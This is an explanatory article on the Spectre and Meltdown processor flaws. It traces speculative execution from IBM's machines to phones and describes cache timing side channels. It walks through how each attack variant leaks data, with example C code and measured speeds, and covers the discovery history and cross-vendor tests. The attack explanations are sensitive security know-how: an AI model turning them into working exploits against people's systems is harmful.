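# Spectre and Meltdown: a flaw shared by competing processor makers, and the comparison with AI training

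## Why every major processor maker adopted speculative execution

Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws in computer processors. Researchers made them public on 3 January 2018, along with working attacks in which one program read data it had no right to see. Both flaws arise from speculative execution, which makes processors faster by running instructions before it is certain that the program needs them. The processor discards any results that turn out not to be needed.

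In *Spectre Attacks*, one of the papers that announced the flaws, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) demonstrated Spectre on processors from Intel and AMD, and on phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm that follow the architecture of Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies. These firms compete and employ separate design teams, but each had adopted speculative execution for much the same reasons, and the weakness came with it. The leading AI developers also train their models in much the same way as one another, so the processor case has become a natural comparison when asking whether those models could share flaws too.

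### Instruction set and microarchitecture

A processor runs a program as a long list of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, fetching the number at a given memory address, or jumping to another place in the list if a value is zero. The instruction set is the published description of what those instructions do, and all software relies on it. The microarchitecture is the internal design a particular processor uses to carry them out. A maker can completely redesign the microarchitecture between models, and old programs will still run as long as the instruction set stays the same.

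*On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces this division to IBM's System/360 computers of 1964. Since then the industry has called a processor correct if it produces the results that the instruction set prescribes, however long it takes. This left designers free to do anything inside the chip as long as the final results were right.

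### Caches

Designers used much of that freedom to hide the slowness of memory. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, published a primer on the subject in the days after the disclosure. According to the primer, one of the company's processors can execute an instruction roughly every 0.5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) but may need up to 100 nanoseconds to read from main memory. A single read can take as long as 200 instructions. Home computers of the early 1980s had no such gap. The BBC Micro took about 2 microseconds to execute an instruction and could read from memory in a quarter of a microsecond.

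A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds copies of recently used data. It works because programs tend to return to the same addresses and to others close by. The processor copies memory into the cache in fixed blocks called lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes, so a program that reads two neighbouring numbers waits for main memory only once. In Raspberry Pi's example, reading both takes a little over 100 nanoseconds, against 200 without a cache. Most processors have several caches, with the smallest and fastest nearest to the part that computes. On recent Intel chips, the largest cache serves all the cores (the chip's separate computing units), so programs running side by side share it.

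### Running ahead of the program

Caches shorten the average wait, but some reads still go all the way to main memory, and the processor wastes time if it sits idle until the data arrives. One remedy is out-of-order execution, in which the processor runs each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, whatever its place in the program. Raspberry Pi illustrates this with six additions that produce t, u, v, w, x and y, where only w depends on an earlier result, v.

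| Cycle | One at a time | Two at a time, in program order | Two at a time, out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | t and u | t and u |
| 2 | u | v | v and x |
| 3 | v | w and x | w and y |
| 4 | w | y | |
| 5 | x | | |
| 6 | y | | |

If the instructions run in program order, half of the second cycle (one tick of the processor's clock) goes unused because w has to wait for v. An out-of-order processor moves x forward to fill the gap and finishes in three cycles. To make the instructions still appear to run one after another, the processor holds finished instructions in a queue called the reorder buffer and makes their results final in program order, a step called retirement.

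Reordering becomes difficult at a branch, an instruction that either jumps to another part of the program or carries on, depending on some value. If the value has not yet arrived from memory, the next instruction is unknown. *Exploiting modern microarchitectures* (Masters and CRob, 2018), a set of slides from the software company Red Hat, gives the example of a program that packs a suitcase with clothes, then an umbrella if it is raining, then everything else. Until the processor has the weather value, it can either wait or guess whether to pack the umbrella.

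The branch predictor makes the guess. The simplest kind keeps a one- or two-bit counter for each branch and predicts from what the branch did last. With two bits, a single odd outcome, such as the end of a long loop, does not change a settled prediction. Later predictors record a branch's last several outcomes and can follow a regular pattern. A separate table, the branch target buffer, records where recent branches jumped to. These methods work because most branches behave as they did before.

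In speculative execution, the processor acts on the guess. It saves a checkpoint of its registers (the few storage slots it computes with), continues along the predicted path, and compares the guess with the real value when that arrives. If the guess was right, it keeps the work; otherwise it restores the checkpoint and starts again on the correct path. Kocher, Genkin and their co-authors point out that performance after a wrong guess is comparable to idling, so the processor loses little time by guessing instead of waiting. However, the discarded work does use energy.

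Suppose a processor can start 4 instructions per cycle and a branch waits 200 cycles for a value from memory. If the processor stops at the branch, it loses up to 200 × 4 = 800 instruction slots. Speculation recovers many of these, but far from all, because the processor can hold only a limited number of unfinished instructions. Hill and colleagues give that limit as 224 for Intel's Skylake design, which starts 4 instructions per cycle. At full speed, Skylake would reach the limit in 56 cycles and then have to stop, having recovered at most 224 of the 800 slots, or 28%.

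The larger gain often comes from the memory reads among those 224 instructions. If one of these reads also needs main memory, its 200-cycle wait begins during the first wait, so the two waits together take little more than 200 cycles instead of 400.

Speculative execution speeds up a processor only if its guesses are good. Suppose that one instruction in six is a branch, so that a full window contains about 37 branches, and that every guess has to be right for the whole window to count. A predictor that is right 95% of the time gets all 37 right only about 15% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time does so about 69% of the time. This is why makers put effort into prediction, and why predictors store a great deal about the past behaviour of whatever programs the chip has been running.

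### From IBM's machines of the 1960s to phones

Speculative execution is older than the cache. IBM designed its Stretch computer in the 1950s and delivered the first one to the Los Alamos laboratory in 1961. According to Smotherman's history, *IBM Stretch (7030)*, the machine's first two units assumed that a branch which depended on an unfinished arithmetic result would not jump, and continued along that path. The machine saved the old values of the registers it changed so that it could restore them after a wrong guess. The designers wanted to start slow memory reads early.

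IBM's engineers had the same aim a few years later. Anderson, Sparacio and Tomasulo (1967), in *The IBM System/360 Model 91*, gave first priority to "alleviating the disparity between storage time and circuit speed". In the same year Tomasulo published the scheduling method that let instructions run out of order on a large scale. With this method, an instruction gets each input as soon as another unit computes it, without waiting for the value to pass through a register.

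Early out-of-order computers were rare and very expensive, and when an instruction failed partway, they could not always determine exactly which earlier instructions had finished. By 1985 researchers had published several solutions, including the reorder buffer, and in the 1990s chips had enough transistors to hold all the necessary circuitry. Intel's Pentium Pro of 1995 had a reorder buffer with 40 entries. AMD, MIPS and Hewlett-Packard brought out-of-order processors to market in 1996, and Digital followed with its Alpha 21264 in 1998. Phone processors made the same change around 2010, when Qualcomm's Scorpion and Arm's Cortex-A9 replaced simpler in-order designs.

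Slow memory is the best-supported reason why separate teams adopted the same techniques, because the designers gave it as their motive at the time, in 1955 and again in 1967. Cheap machines later developed the same gap between processor and memory speed, and their designers then adopted the techniques too.

Sequential software is another reason. Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019) note in *Spectre Attacks*, slides for a security conference, that programmers write programs as a sequence of steps, while fast hardware needs work it can do in parallel. A maker that wanted customers to keep their existing programs had to find the parallelism inside the chip, hidden from programmers. Kocher and colleagues also cite the end of easy gains from physics, with clock speeds mostly stuck after Intel's 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004. That can explain why makers relied more heavily on speculation afterwards,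 but not why Intel, AMD and others had already adopted it in the 1990s.

Market competition also favored speculation. With the instruction set fixed, chips that ran the same programs differed mainly in speed, price and power consumption. Buyers could easily measure speed, but nobody could measure security in the same way. Sun and others kept building large in-order processors after the mid-1990s, and most of these fell behind on speed, though Intel's Itanium 2 and IBM's POWER6 were notable exceptions. Hill and colleagues, including John Hennessy, who co-wrote the standard textbook on processor design, conjecture that simply removing speculation would make it hard to deliver viable high-performance products. Some of them have spent their careers building speculative processors, but the sales record is consistent with their view.

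Rival firms designed their own circuits for speculative execution, but they drew on the same published ideas. Tomasulo's method was in print from 1967 and the work on reorder buffers from the 1980s, and engineers at competing firms could read the same papers and the same textbook. The firms therefore also shared whatever those ideas left out.

Some processor cores do not execute instructions speculatively, including the ARM1176, Cortex-A7 and Cortex-A53 cores in Raspberry Pi's computers of the time, so the company could tell its customers that neither Spectre nor Meltdown affected them. The Cortex-A53 does predict branches and fetch instructions ahead of time. Raspberry Pi explained that executing an instruction early can separate a memory read from the check that decides whether the read is allowed, but fetching it early does not. Cores without speculative execution are still used where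 low cost, small size or low power matters more than speed, as in most microcontrollers and the smaller cores of many phones.

### How time leaks information

A side channel leaks information through a by-product of computing, such as power consumption, sound or time. Hill and colleagues recall a case from the 1970s, when the TENEX operating system compared a typed password with the stored one letter by letter and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could place a guess in memory so that its first letter was at the end of one page (a block of memory) and the rest was on the next, and arrange for a signal whenever the system touched the second page. A signal meant that the first letter was right. The attacker then shifted the guess by one place to test the next letter. For an eight-letter password from a 26-letter alphabet, this cut the work from about 209 billion possible guesses to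 at most 208.

Caches can leak information in a similar way, through timing. Reading data from the cache is faster than reading it from main memory, so anyone who can time a read can tell where the data came from. The Spectre and Meltdown researchers both used a method called Flush+Reload, which exploits this difference. The attacker removes from the cache a line of memory that the attacker's program shares with the victim's, such as part of a common software library. Many processors have a dedicated instruction for this. After the victim's program has run for a while, the attacker times a read of the same line. The read is fast if another program used the line in the meantime and slow if none did.

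The attacker learns which address the victim used, but not its contents. The address alone can reveal a secret, for example when a program uses a secret number to choose which table entry to look up.

Specialists had known about side channels for years. Practical timing attacks on encryption go back to 1996, and the US Department of Defense raised the general concern in its security criteria of 1983–85. But Hill and colleagues write that many people, especially computer architects, thought side channels were "at most a modest concern for the private sector".

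Part of the reason is that older timing attacks seemed to threaten few programs. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), written by engineers who work on Google's Chrome browser, explains that those attacks had only observed computations that a program really performed. The risk therefore seemed limited to programs that compute with secrets, chiefly encryption software, and their developers could harden them one by one.

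Discarded work seemed even safer. When a guess proves wrong, the processor restores its registers, and no later instruction can read the abandoned results. The line of memory that the abandoned work pulled into the cache stays there, but it is a faithful copy of what main memory holds, so it cannot make any program compute a wrong answer. By the industry's definition of correctness, there was nothing to clean up. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), the paper that announced the other flaw, accepts that no security problem arises when judged by the instruction set alone. But the cache still holds a trace of the discarded work, and a timed read can detect it. Designers had treated speculation as isolated, and the attacks of 2018 used such reads to observe its effects from outside.

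### One maker's mistake and a shared design flaw

An ordinary processor fault is an implementation flaw, meaning that the chip departs from its specification. For example, one maker's division circuit might return wrong answers for certain numbers because an engineer left out part of a table. The chip's answers then differ from those the instruction set defines, and the maker publishes a notice of the error, called an erratum. A rival that built a different division circuit would almost certainly not have made the same mistake.

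Spectre is a different kind of flaw. In the 2019 slides, Kocher and colleagues ask whether it is a bug at all, since each part behaves as it should: the predictor learns from history, the registers return to their proper state, the reads fetch data that the victim's program is allowed to read, and the caches are allowed to hold what they hold. Mcilroy and colleagues call the weaknesses fundamental design flaws because they do not come from errata, and list Intel, Arm, AMD, MIPS, IBM and Oracle among the companies that had reported affected products. A shared design flaw, in this sense, comes from a technique that several makers adopted, so it appears even in products that separate teams built from scratch. Testing a chip against its specification will not find the flaw, because the chip meets the specification.

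When Kocher and colleagues first described Meltdown in January 2018, they called the underlying weakness specific to Intel, which made it look like one company's error. A year later, Hill and colleagues also listed some designs from Apple, IBM, and Arm and its licensees as vulnerable. Meltdown depends on more than speculative execution. The processor must also let a forbidden read go ahead and deal with the violation only when the instruction retires, a design choice that several makers, but not all, had made.

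A company that runs half its servers on one maker's chips and half on another's keeps half of them safe if a flaw affects only one maker, but not if it affects a technique both makers use. Suppose, for illustration, that each maker has an independent 5% chance in a given year of a serious implementation flaw. The probability that both halves fail together is then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If there is also a 2% chance that somebody finds a flaw in a shared technique, the probability of a joint failure rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2%, roughly nine times as high. Adding a third supplier that uses the same technique lowers it only to about 2.0%, and adding more such suppliers cannot lower it below 2%.

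Buying from several suppliers may still help a little, since makers differ in the details, as they did with Meltdown. But the protection comes from differences in design, and the number of brands is a poor measure of those. In 2018, a company that wanted some machines to be safe from Spectre needed chips that did not speculate, such as the Cortex-A53, and had to accept slower performance.

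## How the attacks work, as the first laboratory demonstrations showed

The researchers who announced the flaws described three attacks. Variants 1 and 2 are the two forms of Spectre, and variant 3 is Meltdown. In each, the attacker gets the processor to run transient instructions, whose results it will later discard. Those instructions read a secret and then access a memory address that depends on it. Afterwards, the attacker times memory reads to find out which address they accessed.

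### Variant 1: getting past a bounds check

Programs often check that a number supplied from outside is in range before they use it. Kocher and colleagues explained the first variant with two lines of C that do this:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

An array is a numbered row of values, and `array1[x]` means the value at position x. The first line checks whether x is smaller than the length of array1. If it is, the second line fetches the value at that position, multiplies it by 256, and uses the result as a position in array2. Each value is a byte, a number from 0 to 255, so array2 needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 positions, or 64 KB.

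Without the check, whoever supplies x could read far beyond the end of array1, because positions continue through the program's memory. If array1 has 16 entries and a password begins 5,000 bytes after the start of the array, x = 5,000 points to the password's first letter. The check in the first line is the only safeguard, because the processor's memory protection allows the program to read its own data, including the password.

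The attacker first calls this code several times with valid numbers, such as 3 and 7. The check succeeds every time, so the branch predictor starts predicting success. The attacker also clears array1_size from the cache, which makes the next check slow, and clears all of array2. The secret byte should still be in the cache, which is likely if the victim has used it recently.

Then the attacker calls the code with x = 5,000. The processor cannot finish the comparison until array1_size arrives from main memory, which may take a couple of hundred cycles. Meanwhile it follows the prediction and runs the second line. It finds the secret byte in the cache almost at once. If the byte is 75, the code for a capital K, the processor multiplies it by 256 and requests position 19,200 of array2. When array1_size finally arrives, 5,000 is not smaller than 16, so the processor restores its registers and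 continues as if the second line had never run, but the line of memory that holds position 19,200 is now in the cache.

To recover the byte, the attacker reads positions 0, 256, 512 and so on up to 65,280, and times each read. Only the read at 19,200 is fast, so the byte is 19,200 / 256 = 75. Repeating the process with x = 5,001 gives the next letter.

Multiplying the secret by 256 gives each possible value its own cache line. If the code used the secret directly as a position, values 64 to 127 could all fall on the same 64-byte line, and a fast read would show only that the secret was somewhere in that range. In a later version of the paper, Kocher and colleagues multiply by 4,096 instead, which puts each value on a separate page and avoids false signals from processors that load neighbouring lines before a program accesses them.

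An attacker without access to array2 can instead call the victim's code again with a valid x and time the whole call. If the value at that position equals the secret, the call tends to run faster because the line it needs is already in the cache.

The leaking read does not have to come immediately after the check, either. On an Intel Core i7-4650U, the laptop processor Kocher and colleagues used for most of their tests, the attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions in between. Their unoptimised program read about 10 KB per second, so reading a gigabyte would take a little over a day. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language websites use to run code in a visitor's browser, and used it in Google Chrome to read private memory belonging to the browser process. Chrome's developers had made its clock imprecise to hinder timing attacks, but the researchers built a more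 precise one from a second thread that only counted.

Cleaning up the cache after a wrong guess would not be enough to stop such leaks. For example, a discarded multiplication occupies the multiplier for a time that may depend on the numbers involved, so the delay it causes to a later multiplication can reveal something about them. Kocher and colleagues described this channel and several others without building them, and concluded that virtually any observable effect of speculative execution could leak information.

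### Variant 2: steering the victim to code of the attacker's choice

Variant 1 needs a suitable check in the victim's program. Variant 2 exploits indirect branches, jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs, for instance in a table of functions. If the destination has to come from main memory, the processor starts running code at the address predicted by its branch target buffer, a table of recent jumps, while it waits.

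Programs that share a processor core can also share this table. Horn and Gruss explain in *The Story of Meltdown and Spectre* (2018) that Intel's Haswell design looked up entries using only part of a branch's address, sometimes combined with a fingerprint of recent branches, and that the entries often carried no record of which program or user had created them. The attacker's program can therefore make jumps of its own that leave a misleading prediction for the victim.

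The prediction sends the victim to a fragment of code, called a gadget, that already exists in the victim's memory. A simple gadget has one instruction that reads memory at an address the attacker influences and another that reads a second address that depends on the result. When the victim reaches its indirect branch, the processor runs the gadget transiently, with the victim's permissions, until it determines the real destination. This can leak data even if the victim's program has no bugs. Most programs load several megabytes of shared library code, which gives an attacker many places to look for a gadget.

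Kocher and colleagues tested this on Windows. They wrote a victim program that repeatedly read the start of a file and used a standard Windows function to compute a checksum of a secret key and that data. The compiler happened to leave data from the file in two registers at the moment of an indirect branch, which gave anyone who could write the file enough control to carry out the attack. The researchers had not adapted the program to make this happen, and the attack read its memory.

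Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, several of which may run on one physical computer, and the software that hosts them must stop each customer from reading the host's data or other customers' data. Jann Horn, of Google's security research team Project Zero, wanted to read the host's memory from inside a customer's machine. His first version leaked about 6 bits per second, because almost all the attempts to plant a prediction failed. The processor probably gave priority to predictions based on recent branches, and used the planted one only when background activity had pushed those out. Horn then worked out that Haswell's branch history covered roughly the last 26 branches and found a way to imitate it.

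Even so, the attacker needed full control of the customer's operating system, had to know exactly which version of the kernel (the core of an operating system) the host ran, and had to find several memory addresses with separate timing attacks. At 6 bits per second, reading a gigabyte would take about 42 years, but reading a 256-bit encryption key would take 43 seconds if the attacker knew where it was and every bit came out correctly.

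### Meltdown: a race between the data and the fault

In both forms of Spectre, the victim's own code reads data it is allowed to read, while in Meltdown the attacker's program tries to read forbidden data directly.

The kernel's memory usually includes a map of all the physical memory in the machine. Before 2018, the major operating systems placed the kernel's memory in every program's address space, the range of addresses the program can refer to, because this made switching between the program and the kernel faster. A permission bit kept ordinary programs from reading it. If a program tried to read a kernel address, the processor could find the data but would raise a fault, and the operating system would normally end the program.

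Vulnerable processors pass the forbidden byte to the instructions waiting for it and deal with the violation only when the read retires, the point at which results become final. In the short interval before that, those instructions can use the byte. If it is again 75, they multiply it by 4,096 and request position 307,200 of an array that belongs to the attacker. The fault then wipes the registers, but the attacker can find the cache line that was loaded by timing reads of the array.

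Lipp and colleagues describe this as a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. They first tested a harmless program that deliberately caused an error and then, on a line that should never have run, accessed one page of a 256-page array. They used the value 84 to select the page, and timed reads showed that only page 84 was in the cache. The full attack replaces 84 with a byte of kernel memory.

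When the attacker loses the race, the register may already hold zero by the time the next instruction uses it, so a naive attack would report many false zeros. The published attack retries whenever it sees a zero, until a different value appears or the fault arrives. If no line of the array ends up in the cache, it treats the byte as a real zero.

Most of the running time goes to checking the cache afterwards. Recovering a whole byte in one attempt takes 256 timed reads and a single bit takes only one, so the researchers sent one bit at a time. On an Intel Core i7-6700K they read 123 KB per second, with 0.03% of the bytes wrong, when the program caught each fault and carried on. Using Intel's transactional memory, which lets a program undo a group of memory operations without triggering the fault, raised the speed to 503 KB per second, with 0.02% wrong. Reading 8 GB would take about 18 hours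 at the lower speed and about four and a half at the higher one.

### What each attack assumes

| | Variant 1 (Spectre) | Variant 2 (Spectre) | Variant 3 (Meltdown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Supplies numbers to the victim's code and times memory reads | Runs code on the victim's processor core | Runs an ordinary program on the machine |
| What the victim must contain | A check followed by a read that depends on the data | An indirect branch and a usable gadget | No particular code |
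| What can leak | Whatever the victim's code may read | Whatever the victim's code may read | Whatever the kernel has mapped, often all physical memory |
| Speed in an early demonstration | About 10 KB per second | About 6 bits per second, from a virtual machine's host | Up to 503 KB per second |

Lipp and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run any code with the rights of a normal user but had no physical access to the machine. They also assumed a bug-free operating system with the usual protections switched on. Security researchers normally assume a weaker target, since most attacks begin with a software mistake. Because Meltdown worked under these conditions, correcting programming errors could not have prevented it. Operating systems could still defend against it by keeping the kernel's memory out of programs' address spaces, and the major ones soon did.

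Meltdown worked on Linux versions 2.6.32 to 4.13.0 and on Windows 10, on both laboratory computers and rented cloud machines. In one test it recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser. It also read data across containers, which separate customers who share one kernel. All nine processors on which it succeeded were made by Intel.

These results show that the attacks were possible, but the measured speeds are a weaker guide to what an attacker would achieve in practice. The researchers measured Meltdown's speed by reading values they already knew, on a recent chip with transactional memory. When they copied out unknown memory, some bytes were missing, although repeating the attack might have filled the gaps. The uncertainty is greater for Spectre, because its success depends on details such as which registers a compiler uses. Some indirect-branch tests worked on Intel's Skylake design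 but failed on Haswell. Kocher and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether a given piece of code was safe across existing processors, so a failed attempt on one machine is weak evidence that another is safe.

The flaws let an attacker read data but not change it. A stolen password or key can of course be used to do more.

In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, written evidence to a US Senate committee, Manion (2018) said that the publicity had arguably exceeded the actual risk. He worked at the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle security flaws. He thought the danger was greatest where many people can run code on the same machine, as in cloud hosting, and that individual users might not become much safer by installing the updates. This seems right for a computer that runs only software its owner trusts. It is harder to accept for anyone who browses the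 web, because browsers run code from the sites they visit, and the Chrome demonstration needed only such code. Manion himself lists browsers that visit malicious sites among the possible targets.

### Who found the flaws

Manion told the senators that researchers had already discussed these security issues in 1995, and cited a paper on the security pitfalls of Intel's 80x86 processors. Intel released its first out-of-order chip, the Pentium Pro, that same year, so the paper can hardly have described Meltdown as it was carried out in 2017. That attack used a timing method, Flush+Reload, from research published in 2011 and 2014. The paper is evidence that people knew processor design could undermine security, but weaker evidence that anyone had a workable attack.

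By 2016 several researchers were looking for leaks in the kernel's defences. Fogh and Gruss (2016), in *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR*, showed that instructions for loading data early could reveal the kernel's location in memory, which operating systems randomise to make attacks harder. Anders Fogh worked at the German security company G Data, and Daniel Gruss at Graz University of Technology. In interviews published by the Taipei Times in January 2018, the researchers who found the flaws recalled that Fogh and Gruss shared a hotel room at a conference and stayed up discussing the ideas behind the later attacks. Gruss doubted that such a hole could exist, because he thought the chipmakers would have found it in testing. His colleague Michael Schwarz reacted similarly that November.

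The Graz group concentrated on protecting the kernel's location. On 4 May 2017, Gruss (2017) sent the Linux developers' mailing list a patch called KAISER, which removed most of the kernel's memory from the address space of running programs. Horn (2017) replied the next day, with Fogh among those copied in. Horn, then 22, had found Spectre and Meltdown in April, according to the Taipei Times, and he reported them to the chipmakers on 1 June. The Graz group did not know of his discovery, or that their patch would also block Meltdown.

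Fogh had meanwhile tried and failed to read kernel memory himself. *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017), published on 28 July, begins with the obvious objection that the instruction set forbids such a read, and explains why he found this answer unsatisfactory. The post also mentioned unfinished work on what became Spectre, which he called "Pandora's Box". It attracted little attention at the time.

Paul Kocher, a cryptographer, began studying the trade-off between security and performance after he left a full-time job at the chip company Rambus in 2017. He and his co-authors had already reported Spectre when they learned that their work partly overlapped with Project Zero's.

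In late November, Thomas Prescher of the German company Cyberus Technology, a former Intel engineer, spent an evening in Dresden with friends trying to make sense of Fogh's post. He went home and had working code by two in the morning. By then, the Graz researchers had noticed that engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were putting surprising effort into the KAISER patch without always explaining why. They suspected a serious undisclosed attack, tested for one on 3 December, and found Meltdown.

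### What the timing of the discoveries says about the cause

The finders did not all work independently. Prescher started from Fogh's post. Lipp and colleagues, whose paper combined the work of the Graz and Cyberus teams, say that conversations with Fogh ultimately led to their discovery and that the activity around the KAISER patch made them start looking. Horn's report to the chipmakers had set off that activity, so the Graz discovery was partly a consequence of his, even though nobody told the group what he had found.

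The case for independence is stronger for Horn and Kocher, but even they drew on the same published research. For variant 2, Horn relied on *Jump over ASLR*, a 2016 paper on using the branch predictor to learn where another program's code was in memory. Horn and Gruss present the attack as a reversal of that idea, in which the attacker plants information in the shared predictor instead of reading it out. Kocher and colleagues also cite that paper, along with Fogh's negative result.

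Recent changes explain the several discoveries in one year much better than the idea that the flaw was fundamental and therefore easy to find. Timing methods had improved, a run of papers had described leaks from the kernel, and a few people kept talking to each other. Out-of-order processors had been common since the mid-1990s, so an easily found flaw could have been discovered much earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that Horn, Kocher, and the group around Fogh each had an equal chance of succeeding in any of the 23 years from 1995 to 2017. The probability of all three succeeding in the same year would be 1/23 × 1/23, or about 0.2%. Counting only the four years from 2014, when the Flush+Reload paper appeared, gives 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%.

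Meltdown also shows why we can't tell a shared design flaw from one company's mistake just because several groups found it at around the same time. More of the groups found Meltdown than Spectre, yet Meltdown affected fewer designs and at first looked specific to Intel. Researchers would have found it just as quickly if a single Intel engineer had been responsible, because they had Intel machines and the same papers to read.

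The discoveries are better evidence of how hard the flaws were to find. None of the teams needed Intel's confidential designs, so a hostile researcher could also have found the flaws from public sources. Prescher went from reading a blog post to a working test in one night. Horn and Gruss say that Intel's manual already documented the behaviour they exploited, but that they understood its implications only afterwards.

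The mechanism is better evidence of the cause than the timing is. No part of the processor malfunctions in variant 1, and Kocher and colleagues attribute Spectre to a combination of widely used features rather than to an implementation error in any one of them. If they are right, chips from other makers with the same features should leak too, which can be tested by running the attacks on them.

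## What tests across processor makers found

The processor market is close to a natural experiment, because separate teams built chips that use speculative execution but worked out the details independently. An attack that exploits speculative execution itself should work on every maker's chips that use it, while an attack that exploits one team's design choices should fail on rival chips.

Intel and AMD both build x86 chips, so a leak on both might come from the x86 instruction set and have little to do with speculation. Arm, IBM POWER and RISC-V chips use other instruction sets, so a leak on those as well makes that explanation unlikely. A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the chip may be immune or the attackers may have missed some detail of how it works.

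### Sorting the attacks by cause

Within a year of the disclosure, researchers had published many more attacks under confusing names. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) sorted them by what makes the processor discard the transient instructions. An attack is Spectre-type if the cause is a wrong prediction and Meltdown-type if it is a fault. By this rule, Spectre variant 1.2 is Meltdown-type, despite the name its discoverers gave it, because it begins with a forbidden write to read-only memory. Later work adopted these names, including *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre.

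Canella and colleagues then divided the Spectre-type attacks by the predictor they exploit. Variant 1 exploits the predictor for conditional branches, and Variant 2 exploits the one for indirect jumps. A third predictor, the return stack buffer, guesses where the program will continue when a function ends. A fourth guesses whether a memory read depends on an earlier write that has not finished. If it wrongly treats the two as unrelated, the read returns the old contents of memory, which may be a secret that the program was about to overwrite.

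An attacker can train the first three of these predictors in four ways. Within the victim's program, the attacker can make the victim's branch run many times with ordinary inputs, or run a different branch whose address looks the same to the predictor, which often uses only part of the address. The attacker can also train the predictor from a separate program, using a branch at the same address as the victim's branch or at a look-alike address.

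The researchers tried all the combinations with every defence switched off. They mainly used three Intel processors (Skylake, Coffee Lake and Whiskey Lake), two AMD Ryzen processors, and an Arm-based Nvidia Jetson TX1 board.

| What the predictor guesses | Intel | AMD | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a branch jumps (variant 1) | 4 of 4 ways worked | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Where an indirect jump leads (variant 2) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
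| Where a function returns to | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Whether a read depends on an earlier write | Worked | Worked | Worked |

Every predictor leaked on every maker's chips. For variant 1, the results did not differ at all.

The gaps in the table are weak evidence of safety. Canella and colleagues could not use look-alike addresses to steer indirect jumps on AMD and Arm chips, but they suspected that those chips combine the digits of an address in a way the team had not worked out. They also could not train the return predictor on Arm from another program, and thought their test code might be at fault. They encouraged others to keep trying in both cases.

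Earlier researchers had demonstrated attacks on the return predictor only on Intel chips, so a list of affected makers would have included only Intel. When researchers later tested AMD chips, all four ways of attacking the predictor worked there too.

### Why Meltdown spared AMD

Lipp and colleagues also ran Meltdown on several AMD and Arm processors and could not read kernel memory on any of them. They were unsure why, but suggested that their program might have been too slow, or that those chips might run fewer instructions ahead, so that the processor handles the fault before the attack finishes. However, their simplified test, in which code placed after a deliberate fault still loads a page into the cache, worked reliably on both AMD and Arm. Chips from all three makers therefore ran instructions past a fault and left traces in the cache.

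For Meltdown to work, the forbidden value must also reach those instructions. Canella and colleagues explain that AMD's processors replace the data from a faulting read with a dummy value. The attacker's code then receives the dummy, say zero, and reads position 0 of its array whatever the secret byte is, so timing the array reveals nothing about the byte.

Intel began to block Meltdown in hardware with Whiskey Lake, which still runs instructions speculatively and out of order. A maker could therefore have had the speed of these techniques without this leak. It is unclear whether AMD's engineers chose the dummy value to guard against attacks.

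In January 2018, Lipp and colleagues' Meltdown attack failed on both AMD and Arm chips. AMD's chips were immune, but the search on Arm's had been incomplete, and a year later Hill and colleagues listed some Arm designs as vulnerable to Meltdown. Arm itself discovered a related leak, in which a program reads privileged system registers (storage that only the operating system may read) instead of kernel memory. Intel then found that its own chips had the same leak.

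AMD's exemption is also narrower than it first looked. The x86 instruction bound checks an array position and raises a fault if the position is out of range. On two AMD processors, an E2-2000 and a Ryzen Threadripper 1920X, Canella and colleagues found that instructions after a failed check could transiently use the out-of-range value. This was the first working Meltdown-type attack on AMD. It matters much less in practice than Meltdown because it does not let a program read the kernel's memory, and because 64-bit x86 code cannot use the bound instruction.

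Intel's chips handled some faults safely. After a division by zero, the instructions that followed received a zero on both Intel and AMD chips, so there was nothing to steal. Canella and colleagues also found no leaks from misaligned reads or several other kinds of fault, though they acknowledged that their experiments might have failed. The handling of forbidden data evidently varied from one kind of fault to another, so one maker's chips could be safe where another's were not.

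### Later leaks at Intel, AMD and Apple

Foreshadow, published in 2018, is another Meltdown-type attack on Intel chips. When a program uses an address, the processor translates it into a physical location in memory, and it stops if the operating system has marked that block of memory as absent. On the affected chips, the physical address could still reach the first-level cache (the smallest and fastest) after translation stopped. If the cache held data for that address, the processor passed it to later instructions regardless of permissions. A customer's virtual machine partly controls these addresses, so it could read whatever the host or other customers had left in that cache.

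In May 2019, researchers published three more attacks on Intel processors: Fallout, RIDL and ZombieLoad. The attacks read from small buffers that hold data moving between the processor core and memory. A load that failed to complete normally could transiently receive whatever was in such a buffer, including another program's data. The attacker has limited control over which data appears, and usually has to collect many samples and pick out the useful ones.

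These cases made AMD look like the safer maker. *Transient Execution of Non-Canonical Accesses* (2021) tested the common belief that Meltdown-type attacks do not work on AMD processors. The researchers agreed that this was true of the known attacks, but they found a very similar violation involving non-canonical addresses, which fall outside the range that a 64-bit processor accepts as valid. An attacker could use it to strengthen Spectre-type attacks. The researchers took it as a sign that AMD's chips speculate on memory accesses in a similar way to Intel's, and that more flaws of this kind might exist.

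In July 2025, AMD announced a group of flaws called transient scheduler attacks, which affect its Zen 3 and Zen 4 designs, among others. When these chips expect a load to finish quickly, they start the instructions that depend on it early. In some cases the load only appears to finish, and those instructions briefly work with the wrong data, which may belong to another program or to the kernel. Their timing can reveal something about that data.

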